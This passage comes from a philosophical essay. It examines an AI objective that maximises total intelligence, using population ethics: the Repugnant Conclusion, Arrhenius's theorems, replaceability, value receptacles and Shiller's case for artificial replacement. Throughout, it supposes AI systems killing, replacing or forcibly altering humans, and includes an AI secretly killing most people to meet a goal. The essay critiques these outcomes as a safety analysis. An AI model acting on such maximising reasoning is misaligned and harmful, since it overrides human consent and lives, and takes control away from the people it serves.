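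The Repugnant Conclusion also compares two populations without accounting for how one would become the other. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that people already living in the huge population with modest lives might find the small population with excellent lives repugnant, since getting there could mean dying out or even genocide. An AI that maximized T would consider the transition only to the extent that it affected the total.

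The single giant resembles the *utility monster* that Robert Nozick described in 1974. Nozick imagined beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it, and objected that utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. With squared returns, if a one-unit mind gives its only unit to a giant mind with 999,999 units, the giant gains 1,999,999 points, while the small mind loses 1 point and ceases to exist.

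Parfit doubted that anyone could really imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. It seems easier to imagine a mind millions of times as intelligent, though not on every measure, since no mind can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's scale. Squared returns can't go on forever, because signals between the parts of a giant mind travel no faster than light, and at some size further growth will slow it down. The AI would then build as many minds of roughly that size as its resources allowed.

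### Super-beneficiaries

Nozick's monsters were a thought experiment, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI could make them real. They use the term *super-beneficiaries* because "monster" is an insulting name for someone who just has a great capacity to benefit. A super-beneficiary is a possible digital mind that gets far more wellbeing than a human does from the same resources. The paper lists nine ways digital minds might gain this advantage, individually or in vast numbers. The main ones are these.

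- Copying. Software can be duplicated as fast as there is hardware to run it, so digital minds could soon outnumber people.
- Cost of living. Digital minds need no food or housing, and virtual goods are cheap. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- Speed. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so live through thousands of years in one.
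- Designed capacities. Evolution gave people pain and boredom because these helped their ancestors reproduce. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters that much, which may be why the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could leave out the pain and make the pleasures stronger, or give a mind wishes that are trivially easy to fulfill, such as the wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

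Shulman and Bostrom also ask what size of mind would produce the most welfare, and they find the same two possibilities as in the worked example. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size happened to be the human one.

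Their case is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on any single item or theory of wellbeing. However, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they conflate two things. Cheap copying shows that digital minds could collectively outweigh humans, but it doesn't make any one of them a super-beneficiary. The distinction matters to people who think that a large benefit to one individual has a stronger claim than small benefits to many, but it makes no difference to a sum.

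Copying, low living costs and speed would raise total intelligence as well as total wellbeing. The designer of T would have to specify whether t is clock time or time as the mind experiences it, because with clock time, speed counts only if it improves a mind's score. T doesn't count the capacity for pleasure, whereas the total view would at least replace humans with minds that enjoy their existence. Shulman and Bostrom want to avoid both extremes, and suggest a division of resources that leaves humans a tiny but sufficient share.

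### Averages, critical levels and diminishing weights

Philosophers who dislike the Repugnant Conclusion have tried several other formulas for wellbeing. A designer could try the same ones on intelligence.

The simplest alternative to maximizing the sum is to maximize the average. The AI would then not build a trillion dim machines, because their average intelligence is low. But it could raise the average by removing anyone who is below average. In a world with one machine of intelligence 1,000 and nine humans of intelligence 10, the average is 109. Without the humans, it is 1,000. Aliman and Kester give a similar example, in which an AI with the goal of making all people flourish secretly kills most of them, until the few who remain are all flourishing and unaware of the killings.

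The average could instead cover everyone who ever lives, so that nobody leaves it by dying, but this helps only if the designer averages over whole lives. Suppose a human of intelligence 10 and a machine of intelligence 1,000 would each exist for 80 years. The average over all the years that minds exist is 505. If the AI kills the human at 40, the average rises to 670, because it no longer includes 40 low-scoring years. If the designer instead adds up each mind's intelligence over its life and then averages over minds, the killing lowers the average slightly, from 40,400 to 40,200. Killing the human would then not by itself raise the average. The AI would still have a reason to prevent further humans from being born, and to kill living humans if that freed enough resources for the machine.

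Averages have another flaw, which Greaves describes for wellbeing. Adding a few people who suffer can lower the average less than adding many who are happy, but not quite as happy as everyone else. The implication that adding the sufferers is then better is called the Sadistic Conclusion. The same problem arises with intelligence. If a thousand minds each score 100, adding one that scores 0 lowers the average to 99.9, while adding a thousand that score 90 lowers it to 95. An AI maximizing the average should therefore prefer to add the one mind that scores 0.

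A *critical level* is a threshold that a life has to exceed before it adds value. The formula becomes

(q₁ − α) + (q₂ − α) + … + (qₙ − α)

where α is the critical level. In the worked example with fixed costs, setting α at 7.5 changes the best population from 5,000 minds of intelligence 10 to 2,000 minds of intelligence 20. This avoids the dimmest populations, but it doesn't help the human, who now adds 2.5 points and takes up room for 20 minds that add 250.

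A higher threshold puts the human in more danger. If α is 20, a human of intelligence 10 contributes −10 at every moment. Unlike plain T, this objective would give an AI a reason to end that person's life even if keeping them alive took no resources away from other uses.

Greaves presents the choice of α as a dilemma for wellbeing too. A low critical level leads back to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, while under a high one, decent lives count as bad and the Sadistic Conclusion follows. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought the name "sadistic" was unfair, since people who hold the view would regret the existence of those who suffer, but he could not see how the view could be true.

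The remaining option is to give each additional mind less weight. In some versions, the value of a population is its average times a number that grows with population size but levels off. For large populations, this is nearly the same as using the average, and it has the same faults. Theodore Sider described a different version in 1991, as a theoretical possibility and not a serious proposal. It ranks individuals from best off to worst off, divides each one's score by a growing power of a number slightly above 1, and adds the results. With 1.01, the top mind counts in full, the second counts for 1/1.01, the third for 1/1.01², and so on. Any number of minds of intelligence 1 then total no more than 101, so two minds of intelligence 100 rank above them.

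Greaves objects that this formula favors the well-off. Moving some wellbeing from Jim, who has 100, to Bob, who has 20, makes the outcome worse even if none is lost in the transfer. This seems a milder fault for intelligence, since hardly anyone thinks that clever minds owe some of their cleverness to others. But the weights would be disastrous for people who share the world with smarter machines. If a thousand machines rank above the most intelligent human, that human's score is multiplied by about 1/21,000, and every other human's by even less. The AI would gain little from mass-producing minds with little intelligence, and it would lose almost nothing by letting people die.

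### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

It is no accident that every repair causes new trouble. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems to the effect that no way of ranking populations can meet a short list of modest requirements. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, picks out the simplest. It says that no complete and consistent ranking of populations satisfies all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

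- Egalitarian Dominance. If two populations are the same size, everyone in A is equally well off, and everyone in A is better off than everyone in B, then A is better.
- Dominance Addition. Making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people with positive wellbeing, does not make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion. Take any three levels of wellbeing, high, middle and low, and any population at the high level. There is some larger population at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
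- Quality. At least one population in which everyone has the same very high wellbeing is at least as good as any population with very low positive wellbeing.

For the proof, suppose a ranking meets all four conditions, and let H be the excellent population that Quality requires. If everyone in H becomes slightly better off and a large crowd is added at level 1, which is barely positive, the result is no worse than H by Dominance Addition. If the crowd is large enough, Inequality Aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone, crowd included, to be at level 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, it would be better still for everyone to be at level 3. But level 3 is also very low, so a population with very low wellbeing is better than H, which contradicts Quality.

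This is a stricter version of one of Parfit's paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the original, which adds worthwhile lives to an excellent population, evens out the differences in wellbeing, and repeats until everyone is barely above zero. Neither argument relies on summing wellbeing. So the Repugnant Conclusion is not only a problem for the total view, and avoiding it means rejecting some other plausible assumption.

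The theorem proves that the four conditions contradict each other, so at least one is false, but it doesn't show which. The total view satisfies the first three and violates Quality. Greaves notes that anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids the contradiction in every known theorem of this kind.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes that escape harder by replacing Quality with a weaker requirement. This requirement rules out what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that an excellent population is worse than one made up of any number of people in terrible suffering plus enough others whose lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion too. Arrhenius shows that the weaker requirement still conflicts with four others, including Egalitarian Dominance and the condition that slightly harming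 one person can be justified if enough people go from barely good lives to excellent ones. Knutsson rejects that last condition when the one person is already suffering, because he thinks it immoral to let happy people gain at that person's expense, so the theorem poses no problem for someone who shares his view.

The simpler theorem carries over to intelligence if "intelligence" replaces "wellbeing" throughout. Its proof requires only that the levels can be ordered, that at least three of them are very low, and that populations can be any size, so the designer doesn't need a unit of intelligence. Like the total view, T satisfies every condition except Quality. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem doesn't carry over as directly because some of its conditions concern lives with negative wellbeing.

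The theorem is a somewhat weaker paradox for intelligence than for wellbeing, however. Inequality Aversion is convincing for wellbeing because a small loss to the fortunate seems worth a gain to a great many others. It is much less obvious that a world of equal, middling minds is at least as good as one with a few geniuses and a multitude of simple minds. Someone who rejects Inequality Aversion can consistently rank futures by their most intelligent mind. That would avoid favoring the swarm of dim machines, but people would no longer affect the ranking once one machine was smarter than all of them.

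One can also reject Egalitarian Dominance. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* lists the conditions behind six of Arrhenius's theorems, and all six use this one. The condition is close to undeniable for wellbeing. Applied to intelligence, it means that an outcome is better if every mind is more intelligent, which only people who think intelligence has final value need to accept. The theorem is therefore a problem for supporters of T and related views, but not for people who already doubted that intelligence is what we should count.

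Eckersley expects similar conflicts among other goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome against every other. An AI that gives each future a score has such an objective, whatever formula it uses. Aliman and Kester think that rankings which depend on the mental states of the people making them are exempt from the theorems. That seems doubtful, because if such a ranking is complete and consistent at a given moment, the proof applies to it at that moment.

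### What people say about such cases

The theorems matter only to the extent that their conditions are convincing, and philosophers mostly judge this by their own intuitions. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied other people's intuitions through nine online experiments with American participants. (They give the total as 5,776, but the recruitment figures for the nine add up to 4,776.) All the questions were about happiness, so they bear on T, which is also a sum, only by testing whether people think a larger total is better.

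One experiment set the total against the average. Participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people, all at the maximum of 100 on a happiness scale, with a much larger and less happy one. They answered from 1 (the small one is definitely better) to 7 (the large one is definitely better), with 4 meaning equally good. The experimenters told some of them to follow their gut and others to think hard. These are the mean answers for happy populations:

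| Larger civilization | Its total, relative to the small one | Gut answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People gave some weight to total happiness, since they preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 at 100. But once happiness fell to 50, adding people hardly helped, even when the larger civilization had half a million times the total. After reflection, the answers moved toward the total, which is some evidence in its favor, though not enough to reverse the verdict on the last three rows. The experimenters excluded about a quarter of the participants, nearly all for misunderstanding what zero on the scale meant, but report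 the same pattern when they are included.

In another experiment, participants compared two equally happy civilizations, one ten times as large as the other. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (a mean of 5.12 on a similar scale), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). Some worried about crowding even though the experimenters had told them that overpopulation and scarce resources would not be a problem.

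In another experiment, which bears directly on Dominance Addition, participants compared 1,000 people at 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at 10, who live so far away that the two groups never meet. Most leaned toward leaving out the extra people, even though those people had lives worth living and harmed nobody. The focus on averages had a stranger result with unhappy populations. Participants tended to think it better to add 1,000 people at −90 to a world of 1,000 people at −100, and thinking hard weakened this preference but did not remove it. Yet when the experimenters asked in general terms, participants called it bad to create new unhappy people who are less unhappy than the rest. These answers contradict each other, much as one would expect from Arrhenius's theorem.

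Participants thought that adding one extremely happy person to a world of neutral people was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. This goes against many philosophers, who think that creating happy people is neutral. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions*, calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up. Stijn Bruers, a reviewer in the same evaluation, has only weak confidence in this finding because people's answers may depend on which other options they have.

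Participants also said what percentage of a world's 1,000 people would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. If the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the others as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 76%. When the experimenters stipulated that both feelings were mild and exactly equal in strength, the average was 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. T has no such threshold, because suffering does not lower the total.

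## What a total implies for people who already exist

Under T, a person alive today counts only for the intelligence she will add from now on. What she has contributed so far is the same in every future the AI can still bring about, so it drops out of the comparison. If the AI has to choose between letting her live and using her resources for a new mind, the difference in T is

(her intelligence, added up from now until her death) − (the new mind's intelligence, added up over its whole existence)

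T, like the total view, gives no extra weight to a life already under way. Suppose a woman of 40 will live another 40 years at an intelligence of 10, which adds 400 points to the total. A machine that hasn't been built yet would run for 41 years at the same level and add 410. An AI maximizing T should therefore kill the woman if that is what it takes to build the machine, even though she has a daughter and a half-finished novel and the machine would lose nothing by never being built.

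Existing people have one practical advantage, since nobody has to build or educate them. But this only saves resources, and a new mind that needs few enough resources to run will soon make up for those used to build it.

### Three test cases

People could lose out to new minds in at least three ways.

- Killing with replacement. Someone kills the people who exist and gives their resources to new minds. Knutsson describes a version called Suboptimal Earth, in which the replacements might be genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and total wellbeing ends up at least slightly greater.
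- Fading out. Nobody kills anyone, but humans have no successors except AI. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks people should step down if beings who are wiser and more peaceful could live far better lives in their place.
- Crowding out. Humans survive, but nearly all resources and decisions pass to other minds. Patel put a mild form of this to Musk, in which humans stay on Earth while a million varieties of robots get their own star systems.

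Nearly everyone would call killing with replacement the worst of the three, but it tends to score highest under T. In the earlier example with fixed costs, a human scores 10 points a year and uses resources that could run 50 machines with a combined score of 500, so replacing her adds 490 points a year. If she has 40 years left, letting her live them out makes the total 19,600 points lower than killing her today. Fading out loses roughly that much for each living person, and nothing after the last one has died. Crowding out loses 490 points a year per human for as long as there are humans. The order could change if killing people lowered the total enough, for instance because they fought back.

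### Singer on replaceability

*Replaceability* is the claim that creating a new individual can make up for the loss of another, provided the new one is at least as well off. Philosophers have debated it mostly in relation to meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. If farmers kill a happy pig painlessly and use the proceeds to raise another, the new pig's life seems to make up for what the old one lost. Delon recounts in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that the animal advocate Henry Salt dismissed this as "the logic of the larder". Salt thought it nonsense to compare existing with never existing, because a being has to exist before anything can be good or bad for it. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation*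 helped start the modern animal rights movement, agreed with Salt in 1975 but changed his mind a few years later under Parfit's influence.

In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics* (3rd ed.), Singer (2011) explains that whether utilitarians accept the argument depends on whose good they count. On the total view, adding happy beings is good, so a new pig can make up for a dead one. On what he calls the *prior-existence view*, we should do the best we can for those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. A pig that farmers will breed only if they kill another isn't among them, so its happiness can't justify the killing.

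The prior-existence view looks safer, but Singer thinks it can't be the whole truth. In an example he borrows from Parfit, a pregnant woman refuses to take a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman, not yet pregnant, refuses to wait three months to conceive, although a child conceived now will have the same defect and one conceived later will not. Both children have lives worth living. Most people think the two women act equally wrongly, yet the second has harmed nobody, because her child would not have existed if she had waited. To explain what she did wrong, we have to give some weight to the better life of a child who never came to exist, and the prior-existence view doesn't allow this.

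Singer also points out that if it is good to create happy beings, as the total view holds, we should apparently get rid of nearly all humans to make room for a much larger number of small happy animals, such as mice. And if pigs are replaceable, so are humans at a similar mental level. Singer imagines that parents can choose to have their child cloned, with the clone's mind never developing beyond an infant's. The clone lives happily until doctors kill it for its organs, and the recipients' payments fund the rearing of new clones.

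Singer tries to exempt at least self-aware beings from being replaceable. A person can see herself as existing over time and want to go on living, and death frustrates that wish. An animal that is conscious but not self-conscious has no such wish. If someone killed it in its sleep and another animal woke up in its place, Singer argues, it would make no difference from the animals' own point of view. For these beings, "birth and death cancel each other out", whereas the birth of someone else does not make up for a person's death.

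The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised an objection to Peter Singer, who was then a preference utilitarian and so aimed to satisfy preferences as far as possible. If the preferences of others can outweigh a person's wish to live, Hart asked, why can't new preferences, created for the purpose, outweigh it too? Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water around. A new preference is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero.

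This *debit model* implies that every life ends slightly in debt, because nobody gets everything she wants, and so it would be better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. He argued that a universe full of people who love, learn and make music is better than one without any feeling beings, even if some of those people's wishes go unfulfilled. He admitted that it isn't easy to see what to do when the two kinds of value conflict.

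### McMahan's critique

The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan criticized this defense in *Are animals* (McMahan, 2025), published that December in a special journal issue on Singer's work. He begins with the example of thirst. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished conditional desires, which matter only if one is going to stay alive, from categorical ones, which give a person reason to stay alive. The desire for water is usually conditional, but wanting to see one's daughter grow up is categorical, and fulfilling that wish does more than cancel a debt. People begin life without any desires, so if satisfying a new one never did them any good, preferences could never make anyone's life go well. McMahan concludes that forming and satisfying categorical desires must be good for people. If so, it is also good to create someone who will form and satisfy them, and Hart was right.

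Singer's second kind of value doesn't protect existing people. He thinks having children is permissible because the love and joy in a child's life can outweigh the wishes that will go unfulfilled. But then enough love and joy in new people's lives can also outweigh one existing person's wish to live. Singer could say that wishes take priority over any amount of love and joy. That would protect existing people, but it would make it wrong to have children.

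McMahan also doubts that the case of the two women supports replaceability. Each woman will have one child whatever she decides, so the number of people is fixed, whereas someone who chooses between sparing a life and creating one is choosing how many people there will be. He asks us to compare saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 with creating someone who will live to 60. Both choices give somebody sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reason to do either. The two choices score the same on T if both people are equally intelligent throughout the sixty years they gain.

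He argues that people are replaceable under a utilitarian theory if it aims at the most good overall, rather than only at the good of individuals who exist independently of the choice. This is true whether the theory counts preferences or pleasures, and the same should hold for one that counts intelligence. T aims at the most intelligence overall, so people are replaceable under it. T also can't include Singer's exemption for those who want to go on living, because it doesn't count preferences.

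McMahan still thinks Singer was partly right. In his view, how strong an interest someone has in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely she is psychologically connected to the self who will enjoy it. A fetus or newborn has almost no such connections, so its interest in living on is weak, and the reason to have a different, healthier child can sometimes override it. An adult's interest is vastly stronger. McMahan adds that there is more reason to satisfy an existing interest than to produce the same benefit by creating somebody new.

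But a large enough number of new people could outweigh even a very strong interest. McMahan therefore rejects utilitarianism and relies on side constraints against harming and killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. He doesn't regard these constraints as absolute. He thinks killing a person to replace her could be permissible in principle, under extreme conditions, but never in practice. That conclusion is reasonable when people create new people one at a time, but it is less reassuring if an AI could create trillions of happy minds with the resources it takes from humans, because those conditions may be as extreme as any could be.

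Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, more or less concedes the point. He writes that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two kinds of value, and that he had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his book was due. He has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering. Delon notes that on this view persons are replaceable too, though less easily than simpler beings, because their lives are richer and killing them has more side effects.

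### People as receptacles

Singer compared the total view to thinking that it doesn't matter if a vessel holding something precious breaks, as long as its contents go into another without spilling. He warned against taking this comparison too seriously, since pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it. Still, many philosophers think the comparison captures what is wrong with summing value, which is that people become mere receptacles for it. John Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

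The most careful reply is Chappell's *Value Receptacles*. Chappell agrees that the objection defeats crude versions of utilitarianism. He imagines Connie, a utilitarian with two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. She sees that total wellbeing will be the same whichever person she saves, so she is as indifferent as she would be between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a serious mistake, because her only basic desire is for as much wellbeing as possible and she treats each person as a means to it. A better utilitarian would care about each person's wellbeing separately. She would be torn between the two, and after saving one she would regret the other's death for that person's own sake.

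The first of Seth Lazar's two objections, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, is that Connie's attitude makes no sense, because total wellbeing consists of individuals' wellbeing, and nobody could value the whole for its own sake but not the parts. In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) replies that someone offered a massage of the left foot or the right doesn't have a separate wish for each. She wants a certain kind of pleasure, and either foot will do. Chappell seems right, and an AI with T as its objective would regard all minds on Earth as interchangeable in the same way.

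Lazar's other objection is more serious. He thinks the worry about receptacles is about what we may do to people, not our attitudes toward them. Chappell's utilitarian feels the right regret, yet she will still harm one person by X whenever doing so benefits someone else by X + 1. For her, a person remains "a cell in a spreadsheet" and can affect what she does only through their contribution to the total. Lazar holds that people matter unconditionally, so they can affect what others ought to do beyond the effect on their interests. He compares killing people with culling kangaroos in a nature reserve so that the rest don't starve. The cull is defensible, though a manager who felt nothing about it would be callous. Killing people for the same reason is indefensible, no matter how bad the killer feels about it.

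Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, replies that the kangaroo example supports his view. If the manager ought to regret each death, then each kangaroo matters separately, even though the cull goes ahead. So valuing individuals separately doesn't by itself rule out sacrificing them, and anyone who thinks it does needs to argue for it. Lazar grants that his argument depends on an account of moral status that utilitarians reject.

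Chappell may well be right that a utilitarian need not despise the people she sacrifices. But Lazar's point matters more for AI safety, because an AI that cared separately about each person's wellbeing and then maximized the sum would kill the same people as Connie would, even though it would regret killing them.

Chappell also suggests that death may be bad beyond the loss of future happiness, because it cuts off people's plans and projects. Subtracting something for this would change which acts a utilitarian favors, since a slightly happier replacement would no longer make up for a death. But the subtraction would have to be very large to protect anyone from an efficient AI. In the example above, it would have to exceed 19,600 points for a woman whose remaining life is worth 400.

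### Whether the reply works for intelligence

A supporter of T who borrowed Chappell's reply, and said that each mind's intelligence is a separate final good, would also need the step that comes before it. Chappell first asks why pleasure is good, and answers that it is good *for the person who feels it*. He contrasts an agent who values pleasure for that reason with one who wants there to be pleasure in the world whether or not it does anybody any good. To tell them apart, he asks what each would do if they became convinced that some pain was good for a man called Bob. The first would no longer want to relieve the pain for its own sake, but the second still would.

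We can ask a supporter of T the same question. Would she still want Bob to become more intelligent if it made his life worse? If not, she cares about wellbeing and regards intelligence as one ingredient of it. If she would, her reason is not concern for Bob. T implies the second answer, because it counts Bob's intelligence in full whether or not it benefits him.

She could give up the claim that intelligence is good for anyone and still value minds one by one, as an art lover values paintings. Chappell uses art as an example of goods that are distinct from each other, and nothing is good or bad for a painting. This position is coherent and would give her a reason to mourn the loss of an Einstein, but she would be mourning a loss to the world rather than to Einstein. Similarly, a museum may regret selling one painting to save five others, but it has not wronged the painting. It is also doubtful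 that minds are distinct in this way if intelligence is all that matters about them. A technician who has to shut down one of two servers running the same program has no reason to feel torn.

Mogensen's more promising argument, in *Once More, Without Feeling*, is that autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. If so, some intelligent machines might matter for their own sake without having wellbeing. But autonomy is different from intelligence, since a system could score high on Legg and Hutter's measure while pursuing whatever reward it is given. The natural way to respect an autonomous being is to let it govern itself, which an AI that maximized T would do only where that raised the total.

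### Ranking people by ability

A sum of wellbeing at least counts a year of happiness equally whoever has it, whereas T counts a year of an intelligent person's life for more than a year of a less intelligent person's. Suppose two equally happy women of 50 need the same scarce medicine, and either would live for another 30 years with it. One has an intelligence of 10, and the other, who has Down syndrome, has an intelligence of 5. Saving the first adds 300 points and saving the second adds 150. On the total view the two choices are equally good, but an AI following T should save the first, even if the second would live for another 55 years.

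T adds up each person's score over their whole future, so a healthy baby ranks above an elderly professor even though the baby's current score is lower. The lowest-ranked people are those whose scores are low and will stay low, such as a man with advanced dementia or a baby who will die before she learns to talk. The AI would have no reason to comfort either of them unless doing so made them or somebody else more intelligent.

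Rankings like this have an ugly history. The philosopher Alice Crary has described how people in much of Europe and the English-speaking world urged the subordination, abuse and killing of those with cognitive disabilities by comparing them to animals.

Respectable philosophers also take mental capacities into account, as a supporter of T could point out. McMahan holds that moral status depends on psychological capacities and comes in degrees, and finds it plausible, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, that there is less reason not to make some beings of low status suffer. Others dispute this, and *Editorial* (Uzan and Sekyra, 2025), which introduces a special issue on Singer, identifies what grounds moral status as the central disagreement about severely disabled newborns. But even on McMahan's view, the suffering of a less capable being counts for something. Singer insists that sentience is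 enough for equal consideration of interests, so a baby's pain matters as much as a similar pain in an adult. Both philosophers use capacities to work out how much someone has at stake or how strong her claims are. Under T, only capacity counts, and a baby's pain doesn't matter at all.

The supporter could also say that on any scale wide enough for superintelligent machines, all humans score about the same. A physicist and a man with dementia would then add almost the same amount to T. This is probably correct, but it helps neither of them, because both would add very little compared with a machine.

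A better answer is to set a threshold and count every mind above it equally. Lazar suggests something like this when he speaks of full moral status, which he thinks probably rests on the capacity for reason. Most adults would then count equally with each other and with any machine above the threshold. But a high threshold would exclude infants and many disabled people, and one low enough to include them would also include very simple machines. The AI would then get the highest total by filling the world with those machines.

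### Making people smarter against their will

Maximizing total intelligence also favors altering people by force. Suppose an operation would raise a man's intelligence from 10 to 15 for his remaining 40 years. It would add 200 points to the total, even if he refused and was forced to have it. Erasing his memories and his love for his wife in the process wouldn't reduce that gain, as long as his intelligence didn't fall.

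An AI free to use everyone's resources would probably not stop at such a modest improvement. To match the machines that could use his resources, the man would have to become about fifty times as intelligent or live on a fiftieth of what he uses now, perhaps as a computer program, and either change would leave little of the life he has now.

Making people more intelligent whether they want it or not resembles compulsory schooling, which few people object to. But parents and governments make children learn to read mainly for the children's own good, and they stop when the children grow up. Adults may even act against their own interests. Lazar gives the example of ordering Chinese food when one would have enjoyed Indian more, which may be silly but isn't wrong. If adults are free to make that choice, they are surely free to refuse greater intelligence, even if it would benefit them.

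If the man were glad of the operation afterwards, that would be some evidence in its favor, provided the person who woke up still had his memories and cared about the same things. It would be very little evidence if the operation had also changed what he cares about, because a surgeon who can do that can make a patient grateful for any operation. McMahan makes a related point about ordinary desires. He says new desires can make someone's life better only if the person stays closely connected psychologically to who he was before, because otherwise he no longer has the usual reason to look forward to that future as his own.

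A supporter might add that people think badly when they are afraid, so an AI would do better to ask permission before altering them. Delon reports that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued similarly that murder is wrong mainly because of the terror it causes in others. This argument would not restrain an AI that could alter everyone overnight and remove their fear in the process, because nobody would be left to be afraid.

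The supporter could require consent, but that would be a side constraint, not part of the total. The constraint would also have to cover more than killing. If an operation replaced everything in a man's mind, T would rank the result the same as if the AI had killed him and put an equally intelligent mind in his place. An AI told to maximize T without killing anyone could therefore keep every human body alive while replacing the mind in each one.

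## The argument for replacing humanity

Some people think it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place, a view called *successionism*. This could happen without anyone being killed. If people stopped having children and left the planet to AI, everyone alive today could live out a normal life, so a rule against killing would not prevent it. The philosophical case for successionism usually starts from wellbeing, and that version has several humane features that are lost when wellbeing is replaced with intelligence.

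### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article that the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017, calls his conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. Once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and which use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction so that the resources can go to them. He relies on these premises:

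- Artificial minds can have every trait that matters morally, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness, friendship, creativity and whatever free will humans have.
- They can have much better lives than humans do, for fewer resources.
- Where we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

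Shiller grants that machine consciousness is probably the most controversial part of the argument and offers only a sketch of a defense. Engineers are getting better at replicating what neurons do. If neurons control everything people do, a machine with the right artificial neurons could act just like a person. We already believe that other animals have experiences, because they behave somewhat as we do and similar brain processes produce their behavior. Shiller thinks we would be under pressure to believe the same of such a machine. This argument is reasonable for machines that copy how the brain works, but it gives less support for consciousness in machines that produce the same behavior in some other way.

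The premise about better lives, like the case for super-beneficiaries, rests partly on the fact that evolution selected for survival, not happiness. A designer could leave out worn joints, desires that can't be satisfied, and cruelty.

The argument relies mainly on the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller derives it from a weaker principle, that we should not gain a little if future generations would lose far more as a result. Climate change is his example. A different energy policy would lead different couples to have children at different times, so the people who suffer most from a hotter climate would not exist without the policy that caused it. Most of us still think the policy is wrong.

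Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to benefit future generations. In these cases no particular person ends up worse off, because each policy leads to a different group of people. The distinction between making people worse off and failing to make them better off therefore does not apply, and a duty not to lower wellbeing can only mean a duty to choose the group with more of it. He adds that nearly every important policy has both good and bad effects in the far future, so hardly any policy would be permissible if only the bad effects counted.

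The point about mixed effects shows that benefits to future people count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. The other argument is better, but someone could reply that we owe a decent life to whoever comes after us, and that once we have provided for this, we don't have to make way for somebody happier. On this view, ruining the climate would be wrong because people born into it might lack clean water, but it wouldn't follow that humans should die out.

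Shiller also draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should choose the child with the best expected life among those they could have. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks we should choose the artificial child, because being made of silicon makes no moral difference. This stretches Savulescu's principle a long way. By the same reasoning, a couple who want a baby should use an embryo from healthier and more cheerful strangers whenever one is available, but few people would blame them for having their own child instead.

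### No force, no killing

In Shiller's proposal, humanity could decline gradually, with each generation much smaller than the one before. He doesn't recommend forcing extinction on anyone who objects, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. People could still have natural children. The last humans would have to live in relative comfort, because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only where it requires little sacrifice from us. He sees no reason why they should be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants. Shiller leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by staying, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

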